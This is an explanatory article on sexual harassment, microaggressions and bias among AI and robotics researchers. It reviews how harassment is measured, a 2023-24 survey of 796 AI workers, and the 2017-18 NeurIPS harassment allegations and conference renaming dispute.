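# Harassment, exclusion and bias in AI and robotics research groups, and their effect on who builds these systems

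## What counts as harassment and a hostile climate, and how it is measured

Harassment, exclusion and bias among artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics researchers have drawn public attention since the late 2010s, through complaints at conferences, departures from companies and staff surveys. The subject covers both conduct between colleagues, from demeaning remarks to assault, and decisions about who is hired, published or promoted. Most of the research concerns science, engineering and medicine as a whole, of which AI is a small and mostly unmeasured part.

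AI research happens in universities, technology companies and public institutes, usually in small groups under one senior person, such as a doctoral supervisor or a company team lead. Results appear as papers with several authors, and who is listed, and in what order, determines who gets the credit. Hiring committees want letters of reference from senior people who know the candidate's work. Researchers publish at the big annual conferences, where companies also recruit, often at receptions and dinners. People move between universities and companies, and some hold posts in both, so a supervisor's opinion can follow a former student from one employer to the next.

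Other sciences have much the same structure. *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes graduate students who rely on the head of their lab for funding, research direction and recruitment. It remains the standard reference for definitions and figures.

### Three kinds of sexual harassment, and what lies outside them

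The committee treats sexual harassment as a form of discrimination and divides it into three kinds of behaviour, using a scheme that the psychologist Louise Fitzgerald and colleagues began developing in 1988. The examples below are illustrative and do not describe actual cases.

| Kind | What it covers | Example in a research group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender harassment | Words or conduct that demean or exclude people because of their gender, without any sexual advance | A senior engineer tells a lab meeting that women have no head for mathematics |
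| Unwanted sexual attention | Unwelcome advances, verbal or physical, up to and including assault | A well-known researcher keeps asking a student out for drinks at a conference after she has refused |
| Sexual coercion | Making professional or educational treatment depend on sexual activity | A supervisor hints that a good reference letter depends on a sexual relationship |

Gender harassment is by far the most common of these and the one people are least likely to think of as sexual harassment. It can be sexist, such as saying that women do not belong in leadership or are not clever enough for science, or crude, such as sexual insults. The National Academies report calls it a "put-down" and the other two kinds "come-ons". Any of the three kinds can also be ambient, meaning it affects people who see or hear it but are not its target.

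For the report, RTI International, a research institute, interviewed 40 women on science, engineering and medical faculties who had experienced at least one such behaviour in the previous five years. The resulting *Qualitative Study of Sexual Harassment in Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine* (2018), by Clinton-Sherrod, McKay and colleagues, quotes an assistant professor of engineering who said that what she mostly saw was "telling her that she's not as capable as others are". Such treatment was so ordinary in their departments that some of the women had not at first recognised their own experience as harassment.

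US law is narrower than the committee's definition. Sexual assault is always unlawful, and so is sexual coercion, which lawyers call quid pro quo harassment. Gender harassment and unwanted attention are unlawful only when they create a hostile environment, which requires them to be "severe or pervasive" enough to alter someone's conditions of work or education. A single sexist joke in a lab meeting is therefore gender harassment by the committee's definition but usually doesn't violate the law.

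A lab head who humiliates all students, men and women alike, is bullying them but not harassing them in this sense. In practice, the two often occur together. A 2005 study of women in public-sector jobs, cited in *A meta analysis of the antecedents and consequences* (Willness, Steel and Lee, 2007), found that only 1 to 3 percent had experienced sexual harassment on its own, while 22 percent had experienced it along with general rudeness.

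A microaggression is a small slight, often unintended, tied to a person's group, such as assuming that a woman at a robotics stand cannot be technical staff. The National Academies committee thought the term too loose, because some of what it covers is neither minor nor aggressive in intent, and preferred to write about incivility. Implicit bias is an association with a group that affects a person's judgement without their intending it. It concerns decisions more than conduct, and researchers study it mainly by experiment.

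A workplace as a whole has a hostile climate when its members believe that demeaning or excluding treatment is tolerated and that reporting it is risky. Two labs with the same written policy can have very different climates.

### Asking about the label, asking about the behaviour

A survey can ask people directly whether they have experienced sexual harassment, or it can list specific acts without using the phrase and let the researcher decide which ones count. Fitzgerald's Sexual Experiences Questionnaire, the most widely used instrument, takes the second approach. Earlier research on rape had also asked about specific acts, and found that few college students answered yes when asked directly about rape, but many more reported acts that met the legal definition.

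The best-known comparison of the two methods is a meta-analysis by Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues (2003), *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States*. It pools results from 55 probability (randomly selected) samples with more than 86,000 respondents in total. On average, 24 percent of women said they had experienced sexual harassment at work, and 58 percent reported at least one listed behaviour.

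At those averages, among 1,000 working women, the direct question would identify 240 and the list of behaviours 580, so the direct question would miss 340. It mainly misses gender harassment, the most common kind. The National Academies report cites research in which women who had experienced only gender harassment were more than seven times less likely to call it sexual harassment than women who had experienced sexual advances or coercion. The comparison is rough because it uses averages across surveys, not answers from the same women to both questions. It implies that about 41 percent of women who report the behaviour would also call it sexual harassment, whereas the report cites studies that put the share below 20 percent.

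Under the behaviour method, a person usually counts as harassed if she reports a single act, even if it happened only once, so a longer list of acts gives a higher rate. Swartout's *Consultant Report on the University of Texas System Campus Climate Survey* analyses a survey that asked students about 16 acts by faculty or staff. Of all students, men included, 17.4 percent reported sexist hostility, 7.7 percent crude behaviour, 3.1 percent unwanted sexual attention and 1.3 percent coercion, and 20.0 percent reported at least one of these. Without sexist hostility and crude behaviour, the two forms of gender harassment, the total could have been at most 4.4 percent.

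Critics have focused on this point. Quillette's *Redefining Sexual Harassment* (2018), an article in an opinion magazine, noted that the often-repeated figure of 50 percent depends on counting sexist comments, and quoted the questionnaire item "Treated you 'differently' because of your sex". The item is loose, since it doesn't specify hostility, severity or repetition. But harassment is still common under a stricter threshold. In 2016 the RAND Corporation surveyed the US military with questions about behaviour, counted only what would meet the legal standard, and found that 21.4 percent of women had experienced harassment within a year. Earlier surveys of servicewomen, which counted any listed behaviour, had found rates between 41 and 54 percent for each form of gender harassment. The National Academies committee adds that women who do not call their experience harassment suffer much the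 same psychological and professional harm as women who do. On this evidence, the 58 percent is a fair estimate of how many women encounter such behaviour at work, but not of how many have a legal claim.

### Who answers, and what they remember

Measured harassment rates also depend on who answers the survey. People who have been harassed may be more likely to respond, which would raise the rate. Ilies and colleagues found substantially higher rates in convenience samples, where researchers take whoever is easy to reach, than in probability samples. *Climate of the Field* (Hansen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey at a physics conference for undergraduate women in which 74.8 percent reported at least one form of sexual harassment. That figure may well be accurate for the women who answered, but it looks inflated and should not be read as the rate for women in physics.

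Selection can also make harassment rates look too low. Some targets find the subject too painful or humiliating to report even anonymously, so specialists keep the words "sexual harassment" out of a survey's title and place the questions inside a broader study of workplace culture. A low response rate is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the measured rate is too high or too low. In Texas, 28,270 students took part, 12.4 percent of those enrolled. Pennsylvania State University used the same questionnaire and got answers from about 27 percent of the undergraduates it approached, 41 percent of the graduate and law students, and 46 percent of those at its college of medicine. Its harassment rates were higher than those in Texas, the opposite of what one would expect if aggrieved volunteers had inflated the Texas result, though a comparison of two universities is weak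 evidence.

Memory also distorts the answers. People report more incidents when asked about their whole career than about the last year, and some of those incidents will have happened at a previous employer. They are also more likely to forget everyday remarks than shocking events. The National Academies report recommends asking about the last one or two years and reporting women's and men's rates separately, since a combined figure hides how much more often women are targets. Selection and memory may also have affected the results of a survey of 796 people working in AI.

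### How common it is, by field and career stage

These are the report's main figures for women in academic work. The student figures count harassment by faculty or staff only.

| Group of women | Share reporting at least one listed behaviour | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic faculty and staff, US | 58% | Ilies and colleagues |
| Texas, science students (including computer science) | about 20% | National Academies |
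| Texas, engineering students | 27% | Swartout |
| Texas, medical students | 47% | Swartout |
| Penn State, undergraduates | 33% | National Academies |
| Penn State, graduate students | 43% | National Academies |
| Penn State, medical students | 50% | National Academies |

The faculty figure happens to match the average for all workplaces, but in the same meta-analysis the figure was 69 percent for the military, 46 percent for the private sector and 43 percent for government. All of these surveys predate 2003.

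Swartout writes that female engineering students were "34 percent more likely" than students outside science and medicine to experience harassment by staff, and that female medical students were 220 percent more likely. Both figures overstate the gap because they treat odds ratios (1.34 and 3.20) as ratios of probabilities. The 27 percent rate among engineering students means odds of 27 to 73, or 0.37. Dividing by 1.34 gives odds of 0.28, or a rate of about 22 percent, for the comparison group. The medical figures give the same comparison rate. Engineering students therefore faced about a quarter more risk than the comparison group, and medical students a little over twice the risk. The difference for engineering is real but modest, and it was in sexist hostility, since engineering women reported no more crude behaviour, unwanted attention or coercion than others did.

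The Texas survey put computer science under "science", together with biology and psychology, so most AI students would be in the group with the lowest rate. Robotics students might be in either science or engineering. Neither group's figure can stand in for the rate in AI. The science average may understate the rate in computing, although no one measured it, because rates rise with the share of men, and men earned 82 percent of US computer science degrees in 2013, about the same as in engineering.

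Reported rates vary less consistently with career stage than the Penn State rows suggest. In the Texas figures, which include men, graduate students outside medicine reported almost the same rate as undergraduates (20.0 versus 19.4 percent).

Questionnaires that ask only about harassment based on sex miss part of what women of colour experience. Among the female students of science, engineering and medicine in Texas, white women reported more sexual harassment by staff than others did, but women of other backgrounds who had experienced it felt less safe on campus. A study of 474 astronomers and planetary scientists, which the National Academies committee reviewed, found that white women and women of colour were equally likely to experience verbal sexual harassment. Women of colour experienced far more verbal racial harassment, and 40 percent of them had felt unsafe at work because of their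 gender.

### Why so few people report, and why climate predicts harassment

Official complaints are a very poor measure of harassment or a hostile climate. In Texas, 2.2 percent of students who had experienced sexual harassment reported it to their institution. The National Academies report gives 6.4 percent for graduate students in another study, 6 percent for university faculty and staff, and about 25 percent for workers in general. Most targets avoid the harasser, put up with the situation or talk to friends, and make a formal report only when everything else has failed. They fear that no one will believe them or act, that their reputation will suffer, and that they will face retaliation, meaning punishment for complaining or for supporting someone who complains. The fear of retaliation is realistic. In a survey of 1,167 federal employees, those who spoke up about mistreatment faced more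 retaliation the lower their rank.

Complaints are also a skewed sample. They contain more physical conduct and more repeat offenders than surveys find, and many end in confidential agreements that researchers cannot count. A case that becomes public may be an allegation, which is what someone says happened; a finding, which is what an investigation or a court concluded; or a settlement, which ends the dispute by agreement, usually without anyone admitting anything.

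The committee's main conclusion about causes is that organisational climate is "by far, the greatest predictor" of sexual harassment. Climate here means people's beliefs about whether complaining is risky, whether offenders face sanctions, and whether anyone will take a complaint seriously. The claim relies on the meta-analysis by Willness and colleagues, which combined 41 studies with nearly 70,000 respondents and found that perceived tolerance of harassment was the strongest of the predictors it compared. An earlier study, *Antecedents and consequences of sexual harassment in organizations*, tested this idea among women at a large utility company and found general support for a model in which climate and the gender make-up of the job both lead to harassment. The make-up of the workplace also has its own effect. In the federal courts, women who worked almost entirely with men were 1.68 times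 as likely to encounter gender harassment as women in balanced groups.

When the same person describes both the climate and her own treatment in one questionnaire, bad treatment may colour her view of the climate, so the causation could run the other way. Experiments help address this weakness. In one from 1993, college men who had said they were willing to coerce women sexually were more likely to exploit a female trainee after seeing an authority figure do so. The experiment tested students in a laboratory, not a research group over five years, but it shows behaviour changing with the example set by someone in authority. Evidence from 26 interviews with field scientists is consistent with this, since harassment clustered at sites where rules were missing or nobody enforced them. The case that climate causes harassment is good, but less secure than calling climate the strongest predictor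 suggests.

The National Academies report also names four features of academic science that tend to silence targets:

- Trainees depend on advisers and mentors. A student who leaves a harasser's lab may find no one else at the university doing similar work, and then has to start a new line of research or apply to another doctoral programme.
- Science rewards output as if merit alone explained it, and makes no allowance for the work and morale that harassment costs.
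- Some fields have a "macho" culture. Scientists at one field site made snide remarks when women asked to stop for food after a very long day.
- Warnings about particular labs and advisers travel informally, through what people call whisper networks. They protect women, and they also shrink the list of places where a woman can work.

Dependence on a supervisor carries over to AI research almost unchanged, and whisper networks probably exist in any field where the same people meet at the same few conferences. The evidence for macho culture comes largely from remote field sites and hospital wards, and applies less clearly to people writing code. The evidence for all four features comes mostly from interviews, which can explain how silence comes about but not how often it happens.

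### What has changed since 2018

The three-part definition is still the most common one in research, but there is no agreement on it. In October 2025 a workshop in Paris brought together 21 experts from 16 countries. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Workshop on Sexual Harassment in Academia* (2025), the organisers had hoped for a shared global definition, but the participants argued for a common framework that each country could adapt. Many in the European Union prefer the term "gender-based violence", partly to avoid suggesting that harassment is about sex. Anna Bull, who co-founded a British group that works on staff misconduct, questioned the word "unwanted" in survey items, because sexual conduct by someone with power over another person can do harm even when that person does not reject it. In a research group, for example, most of the Texas items about sexual attention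 would miss a relationship between a supervisor and a student, whatever its effect on the rest of the lab.

Sexual harassment appears to be about as common as before. The InterAcademy Partnership summary cites a 2022 survey of 5,200 scientists in 117 countries by the L'Oréal Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos, in which half of the women reported being sexually harassed at work. Whether this figure is comparable to the older 58 percent depends on how the pollsters worded the question.

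The United States still has no high-quality national data on harassment in science and engineering, according to *Measuring Sexual Harassment in STEM*, a plan that Walker-Kulzick, Scolese and colleagues (2024) wrote for the federal government's science statistics agency. None of the agency's existing surveys covers harassment. The researchers recommend a new or supplementary survey with behaviour-based questions and enough detail on race and sexual orientation to distinguish between groups. They write that until such data exist, it is hard to tell whether particular disciplines carry a higher risk; this uncertainty extends to AI.

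## A survey of 796 people working in AI

Five affinity groups, which are organisations of researchers who share an identity or background, ran the closest thing to a survey of the AI field itself from November 2023 to March 2024. The groups were Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI, Queer in AI, LatinX in AI, and Deep Learning Indaba, which organises meetings in Africa. (In machine learning, the basis of most current AI, programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.) Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues published the results in June 2025 in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*. They call the survey a pilot and believe it is the first to question AI professionals extensively across roles, countries, employers and levels of seniority.

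### Recruitment and questions

The organisers advertised the survey at the 2023 Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) conference in New Orleans, one of the largest in machine learning. They also repeatedly emailed the affinity groups' mailing lists. To attract people outside those groups, they ran "spin the wheel" games at the conference, raffled ten gift cards worth $100 each, and personally asked senior people at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part. No employer officially asked its staff to respond.

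The survey was open to anyone whose job involved researching or applying AI, so the sample includes people who build ordinary products with machine learning as well as researchers. Respondents answered about a current employer or one they had left within the past year. Of the 796 who completed the survey, 442 worked or studied in academia and 354 in industry. They tended to be early in their careers, with 243 still working towards a degree and only 53 having 15 or more years of experience. At least 335 had employers in the United States.

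The survey had up to 55 questions, nearly all optional, on subjects such as belonging, pay, well-being, misconduct, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Most were positive statements about the workplace, such as "I am treated with respect", with four possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and no neutral option. The researchers counted the two "disagree" answers as unfavourable, along with any answer other than "never" to questions about how often something happened. Skipped questions and "don't know" answers did not affect the scores.

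People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, so a survey made up of positive statements will probably make workplaces look somewhat better than they are. This affects comparisons between groups less, provided the groups are equally inclined to agree.

### Mostly satisfied, with exceptions

The median and most common answers to every statement about the workplace in general were favourable. Respondents mostly felt they could meet their career goals, had enough say over their work, and would recommend their employer.

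Respondents disagreed most with the statements about pay and being able to disconnect from work, and with "I can report misconduct without fear of retaliation". Abdulsalam and colleagues chart the retaliation result without giving a percentage, so it is better read as a ranking than as a measurement. The result is consistent with wider research on why people stay silent. Nine respondents described personal experiences in a comment box at the end of the survey, and three of them mentioned retaliation for reporting misconduct or sexual harassment.

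Respondents were significantly more likely to disagree that their employer "demonstrates a visible commitment to diversity and inclusion" than to disagree that it says it values DEI. When asked who starts DEI programmes, 533 named members of underrepresented groups, while 84 said their employer had no such programmes. These answers predate the cuts many US employers made to DEI programmes in 2025.

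About 66 percent of respondents said they had never thought about leaving their employer for reasons related to DEI. Another 19.1 percent, or 152 people, had thought about it at least several times a year, including 18 who had done so several times a week. The rest gave no usable answer. Some respondents complained that the scale had no option between "never" and "multiple times a year", so someone who had considered leaving once could not answer accurately. The question also covered only thoughts of leaving, which are much weaker evidence than actual departures.

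Women and other gender minorities made up 77 percent of those 152 people and 70 percent of the whole sample, by the researchers' count. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 6 times in 100 if gender made no difference). Sexual orientation showed a similar gap, 26 percent against 21, with weaker statistical support (p = 0.26), and race showed no notable difference. Respondents with a disability or chronic condition thought about leaving more often than others did, and the statistical support for this difference was much stronger (p = 0.00005).

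### Differences between groups

Overall, men gave fewer unfavourable answers than women, and women gave fewer than people of other genders. Unfavourable answers were also more common among older respondents, those with a disability, and those who were not straight.

The effect of race is harder to isolate. White respondents gave unfavourable answers about as often as some racial minorities did, but about two thirds of the white respondents were women, and women gave less favourable answers overall. East and South Asian respondents gave fewer unfavourable answers than Black and Latino respondents. The researchers therefore split the sample by gender and, to keep each group above 30 people, counted white, East Asian and South Asian respondents together as the racial majority. With these groups, race made a difference, mainly among women and other gender minorities. However, the researchers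 report no significance test for this difference, and combining white and Asian respondents may hide differences between them.

The best-documented gaps concern microaggressions. When asked whether they experienced them at work, 384 people said yes (48 percent of the sample, or 54 percent of those who answered), 327 said never, and 85 did not answer or preferred not to say. The study mostly describes the make-up of the 384, but the rate in each group can be calculated from its counts.

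| Group | Rate in the group | Rate among everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and other gender minorities | 61% (313 of 514) | 25% (71 of 282) |
| Minority sexual orientation | 73% (119 of 164) | 42% (265 of 632) |
| Disability or chronic condition | 65% (60 of 92) | 46% (324 of 704) |

All three differences are statistically significant by a wide margin. The rows overlap, since a disabled bisexual woman counts in all three, so part of the gap for sexual orientation may be due to gender. "Everyone else" also includes people who did not disclose the characteristic. Racial minorities made up 29 percent of those reporting microaggressions and about 30 percent of the sample, which suggests no difference, but the large number of white women in the sample again distorts the comparison.

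The wording of the question accounts for some of these gaps. A straight white man without a disability could hardly say yes to "I experience microaggressions because I am part of an underrepresented group", however badly his colleagues treated him. The question also used the word "microaggressions" instead of describing the behaviour, so it may have missed some people who experience them, just as asking people directly whether they have been sexually harassed misses some who have.

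The survey asked about specific microaggressions only if respondents agreed to give details. Of the 176 who did, only 23 were men. Disabled respondents had the highest rates overall. Racial minorities more often reported that people treated them as foreigners in their own country or assumed they were criminals, and sexual minorities more often reported that colleagues assumed people were heterosexual. The group is too small and self-selected to show how common any of these experiences are in AI.

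Some of the survey's strongest results concern disability, which gets less attention than gender in most writing about AI workplaces. Of the 92 respondents who reported a disability or chronic condition, 46 percent did not feel comfortable discussing physical or cognitive difficulties at work. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a majority, but it is less than half. About 41 percent were not confident that they could ask for adjustments without harming their career. Disabled respondents were also less satisfied that their employer evaluated their performance fairly (p = 0.0077). This last result is weaker than it looks because the study reports about a dozen tests, which gives roughly a 9 percent chance of at least one result this strong even if no real differences exist.

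### Google, Google DeepMind and Apple

One aim of the project was to let job seekers compare employers, but only three had enough respondents: Google DeepMind with 67, Google with 42 and Apple with 30. Google DeepMind's scores were slightly better than those of other employers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Google's and Apple's scores were very close to the rest (p = 0.77 and 0.75). The researchers did not compare universities because even the best-represented one, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had only 12 respondents.

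These results do not show that the three companies are typical. If 30 percent of 30 randomly chosen employees gave an unfavourable answer, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 16 points, so the company could have a serious problem or be an unusually good workplace. And the employees were not randomly chosen. When Women in Machine Learning announced the study to its members, it thanked staff at DeepMind, Google Research and Apple for making the company figures possible. A team whose leader passes on such a survey may well be friendlier than other teams at the same company.

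### What a more typical sample might show

Women were 61 percent of respondents but hold only about 22 percent of AI jobs, according to the estimate the study uses. Women also reported microaggressions far more often than men, so the 48 percent figure is too high for the field as a whole.

A simple correction keeps the rates in the table and changes the share of women. Among 1,000 AI workers, 220 of them women, 134 of the women (61 percent) and about 196 of the other 780 people (25 percent) would report microaggressions. The total is 330, or about a third of the field.

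The survey recorded 482 women and 32 people of other genders, a total of 514, or 65 percent of the sample. But Abdulsalam and colleagues put women and gender minorities at 70 percent when they discuss who thought about leaving. That matches the 557 people not recorded as men, including 43 who gave no gender. If they counted the 313 in the same way, the rates become 56 percent for this larger group and 30 percent for men, and the corrected figure rises to about 36 percent.

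The same correction has a much smaller effect on the share who thought about leaving, which falls from 19 percent to about 15 or 16 percent, because men and women differed less on that question.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the field, because they correct only for gender. Men who found the survey through Queer in AI or at a Women in Machine Learning event may notice or suffer slights more than the average man in AI. If so, the true rate is below a third. The prizes, however, may have lowered the measured rate. Respondents who declined to state their gender, race, sexual orientation or disability status gave more favourable answers than any other group, and the researchers suspect that many of them came for the games and gift cards.

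It is also unclear how many people gave up partway. The researchers report a completion rate of 73 percent, but 796 out of 1,260 participants is 63 percent, and they do not explain the difference. At either rate, several hundred people started the survey without finishing it, and the effect on the results is unknown.

The survey is good evidence that many women, disabled people and sexual minorities in AI experience treatment they regard as microaggressions, but weak evidence of how common such treatment is across the field.

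### No rate of sexual harassment

The survey did not measure how many people in AI have experienced sexual harassment. Its four questions on misconduct concern only the employer's response: whether there are known ways to report it, whether people can use them without fear of retaliation, whether the employer reacts quickly and consistently, and whether those who had made a report were satisfied with the outcome. Some of what people reported as microaggressions would count as gender harassment under the National Academies definition, but the results don't show how much. The 48 percent is therefore not comparable with the 58 percent harassment figure for women in academia.

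Other research communities, some much smaller than AI, have asked more directly about harassment. *A socio-demographic study of the exoplanet direct imaging community II* (2025) covers astronomers who photograph planets around other stars. It found that 28 percent of doctoral students said they had been victims of inappropriate behaviour since January 2020, ranging from condescending remarks to sexual harassment. This was the community's second such survey, and asking everyone about the same period made career stages easier to compare. *Meeting the Needs of the Global Quantum Science Community* (2026) found that 23 percent of the quantum researchers who responded had been direct targets of harmful behaviour, compared with 44 percent in a British survey of astronomers and geophysicists. That gap is hard to interpret because the surveys differed in sampling and questions, and neither figure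 measures such behaviour in AI.

### Other surveys of AI and technology workers

Abdulsalam and colleagues hope to repeat their survey, but no second round seems to have appeared. The most similar recent survey is *State of the nation* (2025) by Women in Data, a British professional network, which surveyed 1,125 men and women working in data and AI in November and December 2025. Thirty-one percent said they had experienced gender bias in decisions at their organisation, and 36 percent said they had witnessed it, yet 74 percent felt included and respected regardless of their gender. The affinity groups' results also show general satisfaction alongside a sizeable minority with bad experiences.

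The two surveys also had similar results on employers' promises. In the British one, 62 percent of respondents thought their organisation was committed to improving gender equality, but only 37 percent thought its efforts were effective. Its respondents were data practitioners in general, many of them analysts and managers who do no AI research, and its questions were more about biased decisions than treatment by colleagues. The similar results make the pattern more believable, but both samples were made up of volunteers, so neither set of percentages can be treated as representative.

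In an older survey of 200 people working in AI by the consulting firm Deloitte, 57 percent said that discrimination had led them to leave an employer, AI Business reported in *Women make up just 26 percent of AI workforce in the US*. That is three times the share in the affinity groups' survey who had even thought repeatedly about leaving. The difference in questions matters, because Deloitte's respondents could have left an employer at any point in their careers, while the newer survey asked about one current or recent job.

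In spring 2026 the British government asked for evidence about women across the technology sector. The Women in Tech Taskforce's *Building a Future Tech Sector That Works for Everyone* summarises 570 responses, 95 percent of them from women. Of the 390 people who explained what holds women and other underrepresented groups back, 56 percent raised workplace culture, a theme that included hostile and male-dominated workplaces but also inflexible hours and poor support for parents. Some respondents described harassment and discrimination. The government published no rate for either, and it could not have calculated a reliable one from volunteers' answers to open questions.

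Another survey, WomenTech Network's *The State of Women in AI* (2026), covers how women around the world build, lead and work with AI. Its organisers were still collecting responses in 2026.

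## Harassment at machine learning conferences, 2010 to 2019

No survey has measured how often people in AI experience sexual harassment, so much of the public evidence consists of individual cases. Some of the best known happened at conferences. In December 2017 Kristian Lum, lead statistician at the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published an essay about how men had treated her at academic meetings. The worst incidents took place at a 2010 conference on Bayesian statistics, which underlies parts of machine learning.

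### Lum's essay

Lum wrote the essay after hearing about a joke made at the closing party of NeurIPS, then known as NIPS, which met that month in Long Beach, California. Bradley Carlin, a biostatistics professor at the University of Minnesota who played keyboard in the amateur band at the party, joked about the sexual misconduct allegations that had forced US Senator Al Franken to resign. Several attendees complained on Twitter, and Carlin apologised on the band's Facebook page. Lum had not been there, but she wrote that she was unsurprised, because the man who made the joke was "widely known to behave inappropriately at conferences".

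Her essay described two men without naming either, according to Bloomberg's *Google Researcher Accused of Sexual Harassment, Roiling AI Field*. She wrote that one, a respected academic, touched her leg during an informal presentation she gave in 2010, told her that her dress was too sexy for the talk, and sent her messages full of innuendo over the following years. People familiar with the alleged conduct identified him as Carlin. She referred to the other man as "S" and called him the worst offender. She alleged that he grabbed her without her consent while a group of researchers were swimming at the end of the conference, and that he also mistreated another woman. Two people who had heard about the conduct from two alleged victims told Bloomberg that S was Steven Scott, a director of statistics research at Google.

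Neither man answered the allegations in detail. Scott wrote that he would love to tell his side but that reporters would have to get it from Google's press office. Carlin wrote that he would like to defend himself but had instructions to say nothing more until his university's equal opportunity office finished an investigation it was about to start. The university confirmed only that it knew of the accusations.

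Google suspended Scott within days, according to a person familiar with the matter. In January 2018, a spokeswoman said that the company had investigated internally and that Scott no longer worked there, but declined to comment further (Bloomberg, 2018). Two years later, Kahn wrote in the Fortune article *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference* that Google had fired Scott and that Carlin had resigned. Neither outlet reported what the two investigations concluded. Lum's description of what happened in 2010 remains an allegation, though other people in the field told similar stories about Scott.

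In the essay, Lum also repeated a story that circulated as a warning among the women graduate students she knew. A student told a senior woman professor that another professor had groped her at a party, and the senior professor supposedly replied that she would have to get used to it if she wanted to stay in the field. The story is secondhand and can't count as evidence of what happened at the party, but it does show what students were learning from each other about the value of a complaint. Lum wrote that men had smacked her on the bottom at conferences many times and that nobody seemed to think it was a problem.

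In a 2018 interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, Lum said she had felt terrified when the essay appeared, because she still published academic papers and "these people will be reviewers for me". She had stopped going to certain conferences, which made it harder to contribute to the field, and had since left academia. She called the 2010 incidents "one factor among many" in that decision and said she was happy with how her career had turned out. Her case is an example of how harassment can push someone out gradually.

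### When the accused works for someone else

Katherine Heller, then an assistant professor at Duke University, recognised Scott in the essay. She told Bloomberg that he had acted inappropriately with a former student of hers, and that several other women researchers had since contacted her with similar stories about other men. She believed women in both Bayesian statistics and machine learning faced a great deal of sexual harassment. Another person, who asked not to be named, said she had seen how Scott behaved with women.

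Heller's account illustrates a practical problem with disciplining people for harassment at conferences. A university can investigate its own staff but cannot discipline a Google employee. Google could discipline Scott, but a university student had no ordinary connection with its personnel department and no particular reason to expect its support. Conference organisers could ban someone from the next conference if they had a procedure for it.

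The International Society for Bayesian Analysis, the main society for the people Lum was writing about, was still setting up such procedures in December 2017. In October, before these were in place, Lum saw that S was a candidate for the society's board and took her concerns to its president, Kerrie Mengersen, and the society removed him from the ballot. This worked because Lum was willing to approach the president personally and senior people were willing to listen. In a small field where conference organizers have often known each other for years, a student could easily find that the person to tell was a friend of the man she wanted to report.

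Lum wrote that she expected people to be even less willing to see a problem with S because he worked for a large technology company, and that she had heard his attendance often came with sponsorship. If that was true, organisers had a financial reason to stay on good terms with him, and so did academics who hoped for research funding from his company.

The profession responded quickly to the essay. In *This is a brave post and everyone in statistics should read it*, published on a widely read statistics blog, Leek (2017) wrote that he and his colleagues believed Lum and that the American Statistical Association was setting up a task force on sexual harassment. The Bayesian society set up its own. Jeff Dean, who led Google's main AI research group, publicly thanked Lum for speaking out but didn't comment on Scott.

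### The dispute over the name NIPS

Attendees at the 2017 conference objected to Carlin's joke, to some of the parties held around the conference, and to jokes about its acronym, which is slang for nipples and has also been used as a racial slur against people of Japanese origin. Elon Musk joked about the acronym on stage at an associated event, some participants wore lewd T-shirts that played on it, and organisers named one pre-conference event TITS.

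In March 2018 professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the conference's board asking for a new name. They argued that the existing one was "vulnerable to sexual puns" and contributed to a hostile environment, as Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018) recounts. The board announced in April that it was considering a change and polled people who had attended in the previous five years. About 2,260 seem to have answered, since the 294 women among them made up 13 percent. Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018), in *What's in a name?*, give the women's answers to the question of whether to change the name:

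| Women's answer | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly support | 74 | 25% |
| Support | 56 | 19% |
| Neither | 47 | 16% |
| Oppose | 41 | 14% |
| Strongly oppose | 76 | 26% |

Women were almost evenly divided, with 130 in favour of a change and 117 against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Men were much less divided, with about 28 percent supporting a change, compared with 44 percent of women, according to figures on Packt Hub, a technology publisher's site.

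About 30 percent of all respondents supported a change to some degree, while about 31 percent strongly disagreed with it, so opponents must have outnumbered supporters once the milder opponents are added. The gap between men and women is far too large to be chance in a poll of this size. The figures therefore don't support Synced's report that supporters and opponents were almost equal in number and that groups of respondents differed very little.

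In October 2018 the board decided to keep the name "for now", because the poll had produced neither a clear consensus nor a popular alternative. Many of the suggested names clashed with existing brands or other conferences, or had offensive meanings in some language. In a second poll, none of six shortlisted names won strong support. The board promised practical measures to make the conference more inclusive.

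Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a research director at the chip company Nvidia, responded on Twitter with the hashtag #ProtestNIPS and a petition. The petition had more than 1,200 signatures within days, The Register (2018) reported, and eventually nearly 2,000, according to The Next Web. The signatories included Dean and Ian Goodfellow, a prominent machine learning researcher. The drug discovery company Recursion Pharma withdrew its sponsorship because of the name. In mid-November, a few weeks before that year's meeting in Montreal, the board adopted the acronym NeurIPS, which had not been an option in the summer's poll. Synced (2018) traced the acronym to a doctoral student at Stanford, who had bought the domain name to set up a parallel site. The conference's full name stayed the same.

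### Was the name itself gender harassment?

Witten and colleagues, including Anandkumar and Dean, argued that the conference's acronym, NIPS, was a form of gender harassment. They used the National Academies definition, which requires no sexual advance. Besides the jokes and T-shirts of 2017, they noted that anyone searching for the conference online came across pornography, and that students reported receiving links from their own faculty advisers to a pornographic site with almost the same address. In their view, a name that regularly has such results demeans women in the field, whether or not the people who chose it meant any harm.

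The founders chose the name in 1987, and the foundation behind the conference cited the Oxford English Dictionary as evidence that the slang meaning came into use only years later. This answers the suspicion that the double meaning was deliberate, but not the complaint about its effects. Some of the board's supporters feared that nobody would recognise a renamed conference as a leading one, which matters to young researchers whose careers depend on where they publish. Witten and colleagues replied that machine learning researchers were clever enough to cope, and they were right, as NeurIPS is still one of the largest conferences in the field. The board also described a new name as merely symbolic compared with the concrete steps it was planning, but it could do both, and it did so within a month.

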